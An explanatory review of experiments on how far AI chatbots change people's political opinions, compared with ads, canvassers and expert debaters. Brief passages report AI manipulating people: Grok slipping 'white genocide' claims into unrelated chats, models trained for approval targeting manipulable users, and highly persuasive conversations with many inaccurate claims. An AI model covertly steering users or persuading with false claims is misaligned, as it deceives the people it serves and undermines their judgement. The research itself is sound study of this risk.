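# Whether AI can persuade people, and whether it can do so without their noticing

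## What persuasion is and how researchers measure it

Persuasion is the act of changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. Advertisers, politicians and friends all do it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts the world's advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion. Until a few years ago, a person had to write nearly every message. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write an argument, suggest the next sentence of an email, keep up a long conversation or fill a social media account with posts.

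One claim is that AI systems already shape what people believe through everyday content, such as posts and songs, without people noticing. This claim combines four questions: whether anyone makes such content with AI, whether it reaches people, whether they notice what it is, and whether it changes their views. A yes to one tells us little about the others. A propagandist can run a thousand fake accounts that almost nobody reads, and a song can reach millions of listeners without changing their opinions. People can also know they are talking to a machine and still change their minds, in which case the AI has persuaded them, but not secretly.

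### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that nuclear power stations often leak. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as opposition to building more of them. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition, voting or giving money. Someone can learn that leaks are rare and still oppose new power stations, or become more favourable to them and still vote as before.

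The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues distinguished opinions (the answer a person usually gives to a question) from attitudes (the inclination to approach or avoid something). Burtell and Woodside use this distinction and consider changes in attitude more dangerous, because attitudes are more closely tied to action. Most research on AI persuasion records answers on a rating scale, which are opinions in Hovland's terms. Further evidence is needed to show that anyone acted differently.

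Persuasion usually involves someone who is trying to persuade, but Burtell and Woodside drop that requirement for AI. In their example, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had long exchanges with the company's conversational model LaMDA and became convinced in 2022 that it was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which does not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses the narrower term "rational persuasion" for influence that is open about its goals and uses trustworthy evidence. It counts exploiting mental shortcuts and misrepresenting information as forms of manipulation.

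The line is hard to draw in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as contentious among researchers. If a chatbot gives a user twenty true statistics that all support the same side of a question, the user can check each one but cannot easily check what the chatbot left out. It is unclear whether the chatbot has made a reasoned case or tricked the user.

### What a person can fail to notice

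Manipulation often works covertly, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out, but secrecy and manipulation are different. An advertisement that plays on fear can manipulate a viewer who knows it is an advertisement, while an anonymous article can give sound reasons. So it helps to specify what the person hasn't noticed.

People may not realise that AI made the content. For example, a resident might read a comment about a new cycle lane on a neighbourhood forum and assume another resident wrote it, when an LLM did.

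People may know they are talking to an AI and still miss the intent to persuade. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for help with a household budget and get a reply that includes a friendly aside in favour of a policy the chatbot's operator wants to promote. The user takes the aside as part of the help. Researchers call this stealth persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a clumsy real case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok put claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

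People may also not notice that their own view has changed. For example, a student might write an essay with a writing assistant that keeps suggesting favourable sentences about the subject. The student may finish with a more favourable view of the subject than before, but believe they always held it.

A label reading "written by AI" helps only readers who don't know that an AI wrote the text. The student in the last example knew about the assistant from the start, so the label would not help them.

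### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign paid participants to different messages or conversations and then question them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments of this kind, which together involved 76,977 adults in the UK and covered 707 political issues.

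1. Each participant reads a statement of opinion and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks with an LLM that has instructions to argue for one side. The control group gets no persuasion on the issue; often its members talk with a chatbot about something harmless.
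4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's average.
6. In some studies they invite people back weeks later and ask once more.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody measured. The study needs a control group because people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as rereading the statement, seeing the news or placing the slider carelessly. These changes are equal on average in both groups, so subtracting the control group's average change from the chatbot group's removes them.

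In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the first of the three studies, they followed up with participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

The design has weak points. Some people quit after the computer has assigned them to a group, and if more quit one group than the other, the groups are no longer alike. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants this way, and checked that their main results held when they assumed that the people who quit had not changed their views. A harder problem is that participants who have just listened to an argument can guess what the researcher hopes to see, and may move the slider to be polite. The experiment also measures only the effect of a persuasive conversation,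 not how often such conversations happen in ordinary life.

### Why researchers do not simply ask

A much cheaper approach is to ask people whether a message changed their mind, as pollsters often do. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, one poll asked voters whether the allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% answered "more likely".

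Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, compared people's own reports of how their attitudes changed with the results of experiments. They used ten pieces of political information and looked at Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave twenty comparisons. In twelve of them, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment.

One of the ten concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, Democrats who read about the accusation rated Cornish almost the same as Democrats who did not, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Republicans who read about it rated him two points lower on a seven-point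 scale than Republicans who did not. The groups had only a few dozen people each, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Graham and Coppock's explanation is that people who are asked how their view has changed report their current view instead. The Alabama voters were probably saying that they supported Moore regardless. People also tend to remember their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. It works better to ask people for their current view and then ask them to imagine what it would have been without the information. This method got the direction of the effect wrong in three of the twenty comparisons. Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2023) had the same problem in *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?* when they asked people directly how a federal indictment of Donald Trump had changed their attitudes. The answers split along party lines and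 implied implausibly large effects.

So people's reports that a chatbot did or did not change their minds are weak evidence either way. Self-reports are more useful for the other two kinds of unnoticed influence, because readers can say whether they thought that a human wrote a post or that a chatbot was neutral.

### Points and standard deviations

Studies report their effects in several units, and the same result can look large in one and modest in another. In an invented experiment, 400 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" on a 0–100 scale. They are split into two equal groups, each with a starting average of 50. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for closing the centre, and its average rises to 59. The control group talks about gardening, and its average rises to 51. The effect is 59 − 51 = 8 points, because one point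 of the treatment group's 9-point rise would have happened anyway.

To compare this 8-point effect with results from a study that used a different scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations.

Researchers can also compare the share of people on each side of the midpoint. If 64% of the treatment group end above it, against 52% of the control group, the same conversations have an effect of 12 percentage points. This figure depends heavily on how many people started near the middle, where a small shift is enough to move them across. None of the three measures shows how the change was distributed among individuals. An average change of 8 points could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in five moved by 40 points and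 the rest didn't move.

In one part of a study by Velez and colleagues, participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Such a scale spans four points, so the shift equals about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Simon compares a ten-point shift to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it, while still preferring wine. When the researchers treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no ballot proposal, the shift was 21 percentage points.

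### How far campaigns moved people before AI

These figures mean little unless compared with what human persuaders achieve. American election campaigns are the best-studied case, and their effects are small.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people, which tested 49 advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign. Some participants watched campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point out of 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were similar for both parties and for attack and promotional advertisements.

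Single experiments in the series were noisy. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives a corrected figure of 0.43 points for the largest positive estimate, more than eight times the average. If journals had published only the weeks with striking results, advertising would look powerful, which is a reason to be cautious about any single startling result on AI. The average also describes only the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands, and the whole campaign may have had a larger effect.

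Later studies using other methods found effects of similar size. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that campaigns had run on 617 advertisements, and found small but meaningful differences in persuasiveness between the advertisements. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) examined vote shares after an advertising effort with more than 1.1 million impressions and found little change.

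Campaigns also send letters, make phone calls and knock on doors. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pools 40 earlier field experiments and adds nine original ones. The average effects differ a good deal by type of election and by timing. The last column gives the range of values compatible with the data.

| Type of vote and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% range |
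|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, calls and visits only, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

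An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign changes the vote of about one in 800 people it contacts. Kalla and Broockman think the effect is so small because voters near a general election have already heard the arguments and can go by the party label. Contact did work for ballot measures, which carry no party label. Most experiments on AI measure opinions about policies, so about three points is a fairer human benchmark for them than zero.

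The timing of the measurement matters just as much. In one of Kalla and Broockman's experiments, canvassers in Ohio visited voters in late August and early September 2016 to promote the Democratic candidate for the Senate. To limit politeness effects, the organisers collected opinions through a separate online survey with dozens of questions on other subjects. Soon after the visits, support for the candidate was up by 0.12 standard deviations. In an evenly split race, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so this is about six percentage points. Around election day, the effect on the same voters was zero. AI experiments usually take their main measurement minutes after the conversation ends, so their results should be compared with the six-point effect.

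## How a conversation with a chatbot changes minds

When a chatbot argues with someone, it writes nearly all the words. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments in which Americans discussed immigration or the minimum wage with a chatbot. The median conversation took seven turns. The participant typed 68 words in total, while the chatbot wrote 614 in the first experiment and 757 in the second.

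Before the conversation starts, the researchers give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the participant does not see. The prompt specifies which side to argue for and may also specify how to argue. Each time the participant writes a message, the model generates a reply based on the whole conversation so far.

Suppose a woman opposes letting illegal immigrants pay the reduced college fees that American states offer their residents. A chatbot asks why, and she says local taxpayers would bear the cost. The chatbot agrees that cost matters, then gives figures on the taxes these families pay and on what graduates earn. When she says her real objection is to people jumping the queue, the chatbot drops the tax argument and turns to fairness. A leaflet about taxes could not have changed its argument in response to her.

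To measure how much a conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a persuasive 200-word message from the same model instead. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points on the 0–100 scale, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Some of the remaining third may come from length, since a nine-minute conversation contains far more argument than 200 words do.

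### Size, training and instructions

The three experiments also varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. The table shows the size of the effect without each change and how many points the change added.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |
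| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive draft reply, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive draft reply, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The figure for computing power is an average over 17 models, and the largest took tens of thousands of times more computing to train than the smallest. Among models whose final training was done by different companies, each using its own methods, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although those two models are probably much larger.

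The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the gap between them must come from post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot. OpenAI does not disclose enough to show which part of that training was responsible. The company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to persuade. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study, but this made no measurable difference. They then trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most.

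This selection worked well on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model small enough for a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference. A company can stop its own chatbot from campaigning, but this would not stop someone from campaigning with a small downloaded model and a selection step.

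### Facts and evidence

The Levers experiments tested eight versions of the model's instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing, a technique that canvassers call deep canvassing. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the simplest version. Moral appeals and deep canvassing moved people less than the simplest version did.

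To see why, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight versions, the number of claims per conversation correlated strongly with persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across all the combinations of model, training and instruction, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

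This is good evidence that information matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and an instruction to use evidence probably also changes a reply's tone and structure. Selecting among draft replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain, so the selected replies must have been better in some other respect too.

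Other research also suggests that facts help chatbots persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. In a commentary on that study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies the team analysed. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. Lin and colleagues also forbade some chatbots to use facts, which made them less effective, though Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may simply make a model worse at conversation.

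Chen and colleagues, however, gave the same facts-and-evidence instruction to seven newer models and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the share of people won over from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, too large a drop to put down to chance. With GPT-5, the share fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok models did slightly better with the instruction, but chance could easily explain the differences.

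The researchers then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Conversations heavy in named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Calls to action, such as urging the participant to sign a petition or ring a state representative, had the strongest link with persuasion. GPT-5 made them unusually often when it had no instruction about facts. Chatbots that directly rebutted the participant were less persuasive. None of this shows cause and effect, because a chatbot may suggest a petition when the participant is already starting to agree, and use more statistics or rebuttals when the participant is not.

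The two sets of results are compatible if newer models already use about as much evidence as helps, so that an instruction to add more leaves less room for other things. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. There is a strong case that information accounts for much of the persuasion by models up to spring 2025, but instructing later models to supply more of it is no longer a dependable way to make them persuasive.

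Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined every advantage. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combination of chatbot, training, instructions and personal information, and then checked how far those participants' views had actually moved. They had moved 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, and fact-checking rated 30% of those claims inaccurate.

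### Effects on voters

Most of the issues in these experiments were policies that people may have had only loose opinions about. Changing voters' minds about candidates in a national election is a harder test, because voters usually know the candidates well.

Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment with more than 2,300 people two months before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant exchanged a few rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. A conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 0–100 scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Shifts there were larger, at around ten points among voters who had initially opposed the chatbot's candidate,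 according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect also reached double digits.

The pattern resembles what Kalla and Broockman found for human canvassers, who had little influence in general elections and more on ballot measures. It also fits the idea that people change their minds most when they learn something new, since few Americans probably had much left to learn about Trump by autumn 2024. But the experiments differed in country, candidates and timing, so they cannot show which of these explains the different results.

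The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing supporters' views. One reason may be that a voter who already rates a candidate at 90 out of 100 can go up by only ten points. The average effect across all voters is therefore smaller than the average effect among opponents, and reports on AI persuasion do not always state which one they are using.

About a third of the effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* remained more than a month later, close to the 36% to 42% in the Levers experiments. For the American effect, that third is little more than one point, but the Ohio canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's experiment had no effect by election day. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both chatbot studies, Argyle (2025) judges AI to be an effective but not extraordinary persuader.

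All of this is overt persuasion. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and many changed their answers anyway. People who had not agreed to take part in a study might end the conversation as soon as they noticed the AI trying to persuade them.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Four or ten points is much more than the one point that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured for presidential campaign advertisements, but the studies used different participants, subjects and questions. Testing chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment gives a cleaner comparison, and Chen and colleagues did this for one issue.

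In August 2025, researchers recruited 12,988 people. Some were asked whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Of these, some watched a video unrelated to politics, others watched an advocate argue in favor for 30 to 60 seconds, and the rest talked with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The advocate's video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four, raised it by 18.8.

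Such figures can mislead when read in isolation. The video's effect was almost twenty times the 0.7 points by which presidential advertisements moved voting intentions, but college fees for immigrants are a narrower matter than the choice of a president, and the researchers counted anyone who went from neutral to mildly in favour as a new supporter. Comparing the chatbot with the video is more informative. On this issue, the chatbot's effect was about one and a half times as large, but it used 614 words, while a speaker gets through perhaps 75 to 150 in such a video.

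The comparison on the minimum wage is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used a result from their earlier experiment, in which an advertisement moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced this to 5.9. The chatbots moved opinion by an average of 13.6 points, which is 7.7 more than the advertisement with the adjustment and 3.9 more without it. The earlier experiment used an older model, Claude 3.5, and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

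A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people, without advertisements. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. On the minimum wage, Claude changed the position of 16.7% of people and Grok 10.7%, with the other two in between. The models ranked in the same order on immigration, but that ranking is far less certain. Only four of the seven models were ever tested in the same experiment as an advertisement, and only on immigration.

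The direction of the argument mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 26.2 percentage points when it argued for the two policies, which Democrats tend to favour, and by 11.8 when it argued against them. Different people took part in the two cases, so opponents of these policies may simply have been easier to persuade than supporters.

### Tailoring the argument to the person

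After the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, press reports claimed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had swayed voters with messages tailored to their personalities. Since then, many people have seen personalisation as the main danger of AI persuasion. A chatbot that knows someone's age, politics and worries could in theory find the argument most likely to persuade them.

Tailoring an argument to the listener helps only if people differ in which arguments persuade them. If one argument shifts everyone by eight points and another shifts everyone by six, the persuader should always use the first, whoever is listening. Personal information is useful only if the second argument works better than the first on some group the persuader can identify.

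Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways to personalize the conversation. In the first, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. In the third, the system that chose among draft replies also used those details. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the 8.5 that a conversation achieved without it, and no single method added more than one point.

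Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler design in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*. They used a language model to produce many versions of an argument in the same tone, so that only the feature under test changed. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that the AI moderated people's views, but neither highly customised messages nor interactive conversations worked better than a single generic argument.

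This contradicts the Levers experiments, which found that conversation had a clear advantage of about three points. Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and about 53,000 for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Researchers can reduce these numbers by taking people's starting answers into account, but detecting a gain as small as 0.43 points would still require thousands in each group. Most studies of personalisation are far too small to distinguish a slight benefit from none.

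That may be why studies of personalised persuasion disagree. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites one experiment in which GPT-4 debated better when it had personal information about its opponent, another in which personalised messages beat generic ones, and a third in which political microtargeting added little. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Tailored messages raised more money than generic ones only in the second, and in both, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Tailoring could therefore hurt a persuader who is only guessing what people are like.

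A chatbot's warmth and personality can also affect how people feel without reliably changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving that varied a chatbot's emotional language and displayed personality. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not change consistently.

The evidence against tailoring has two limits. First, any conversation is already partly tailored, because the chatbot answers what the person has just written. The small gain in the Levers experiments is only what a profile adds to that. Second, the profiles held just a dozen or so facts and a short explanation. An assistant with access to years of someone's messages would know much more, and these experiments do not cover that case.

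A chatbot can also use personal information to choose whom to persuade rather than which argument to make. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* cites Williams and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to win users' approval learn to single out the users most open to manipulation. Because this harms only a few users, it would barely change an average over all participants. The paper also cites a study by Akbulut and colleagues (2026) with 10,101 participants, in which a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it manipulated people. Counting the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies is therefore a poor way to measure how much it influences people.

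### On the telephone

Outside the laboratory, American campaigns have begun experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Speech is a natural next step, and it carries information that text lacks.

Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and his colleagues investigated why earlier research had often found women less persuasive than men in politics, in an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2026. Studies with human callers cannot settle this, because men and women differ in wording as well as in voice, and even trained actors struggle to keep their speech habits constant. With an AI, the researchers could change the voice while keeping its instructions the same.

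In May and June 2025, about 4,300 American adults answered three questions each on government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor. Researchers then assigned each person one of the two subjects, and an AI with a male-sounding or female-sounding voice phoned them (Dolan, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, 2026). According to the Russian newspaper Век (*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026), software turned the participant's speech into text, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. The AI asked for the person's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Calls took two or three minutes.

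On average, opinions moved towards the AI's side. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall. People shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor. Women shifted more than men, but the researchers could not assign participants' gender, so they cannot say that it caused the difference. The team's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, describes important penalties for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век's account of the published version calls this penalty small and says it comes from an exploratory analysis of subgroups, the kind of result that often disappears when someone repeats the experiment.

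Participants learned beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but the voice did not say so during the call. The experiment therefore does not show how people would respond to an unexpected call from a voice they believed was human.

A spoken conversation can shift opinions even when nobody has told the AI to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with a language model that was told to argue for one side, told to argue for the other, or given no side to argue. Opinions shifted in all three cases compared with a control group. When the model had no assigned side, the shift was larger among people who had initially disagreed with it.

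## How AI compares with human persuaders, and whether people act on it

Until 2025, most experiments comparing language models with human persuaders found little difference between them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is half a point on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25. The 95% range ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for either side.

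The studies' results varied more than chance would produce, but twelve results were too few to show why. Five of the twelve came from models of the GPT-3 family, and seven compared single messages, which give a chatbot no chance to answer objections. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and subject together. In their analysis, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages, but they estimated six quantities from twelve results and warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

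Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 live for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 did about as well as a human without these details. When GPT-4 had them, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no such details. This means that, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time.

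After correcting a calculation error, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The result is therefore weaker evidence for tailoring than it first seemed, and it no longer conflicts with the very small benefit of personal information in the Levers experiments.

Experienced debaters did no better than ordinary participants against the models of that period. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, won 51.2% of the verdicts in 100 debates against 20 experienced humans. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had written which side. Their verdicts measure how well the model debated, which may differ from how much it would have changed anyone's opinion.

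One objection to these comparisons is that the humans had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore rewarded human persuaders for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. A persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, picked at random by a computer, so a persuader with no influence would succeed 50% of the time. Human persuaders succeeded 59.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5%. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, succeeded 62.6% of the time, not reliably more than the humans' 59.3% on the same types of question.

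Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question, mostly because people followed Claude less often when it argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders did not become less persuasive. Results from a single conversation may therefore overstate how persuasive a chatbot is with someone who talks to it repeatedly and can sometimes tell when it is misleading them.

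### Contests with skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, had different results. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. Three of its four experiments followed the standard design, with ten positions on British policy. Participants chatted in writing with a human persuader, a persuasive AI or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

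The AI models included several versions of Claude and GPT, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all instructed to argue from information. The table describes each group of humans and shows AI's lead over it on a 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary members of an online survey panel | 8.2 |
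| Tournament winners | 87 | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Had competed at world championships; about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare the issues | 5.9 |

The experts could win bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The debaters chose their issues and researched them in advance. Even so, the experts moved people by only about nine points, compared with roughly 14 for AI in the same experiments.

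Individual talent made little difference. The researchers estimate that persuasiveness varied within each group of persuaders by a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and that no individual layperson or debater was more persuasive than the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

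Some of AI's advantage could in principle come from dropout, because in two of the experiments slightly more people quit after meeting a human persuader than after meeting an AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, AI was still more persuasive. It was also more persuasive in each participant's first session alone, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined.

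The setting favoured the AI in some ways. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared. Human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were talking to, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with some trust. Most canvassers probably don't do their best work by typing.

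Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes typical professionals from the best human persuaders, such as a leading diplomat or a politician who is exceptionally good on television. He also counts building relationships and shaping what a whole community takes for granted as persuasion, and written chats with strangers test neither. The contests are strong evidence that AI beats skilled people at short written arguments, but much weaker evidence of how it would compare with a senior negotiator who has a month to win someone over.

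### Coaching, speed and length

The debaters might have lost because they did not know what persuades survey participants. Their practice conversations had given them no feedback on how persuasive they were. So Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 of them back and gave them a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations.

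The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Before coaching, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points when compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment, so coaching may have helped a little. But the two figures come from different experiments, and the debaters who returned may have been more motivated than those who didn't.

In the same experiment, the researchers also handicapped the AI in some conversations by making it wait about as long as a debater would before each reply and cutting its messages to a similar length. Without these limits, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words.

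Cutting the length was awkward because models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the next target is:

(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations and should average 51 overall, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The constrained AI averaged 55 words with a delay of 92 seconds, both very close to the debaters' figures.

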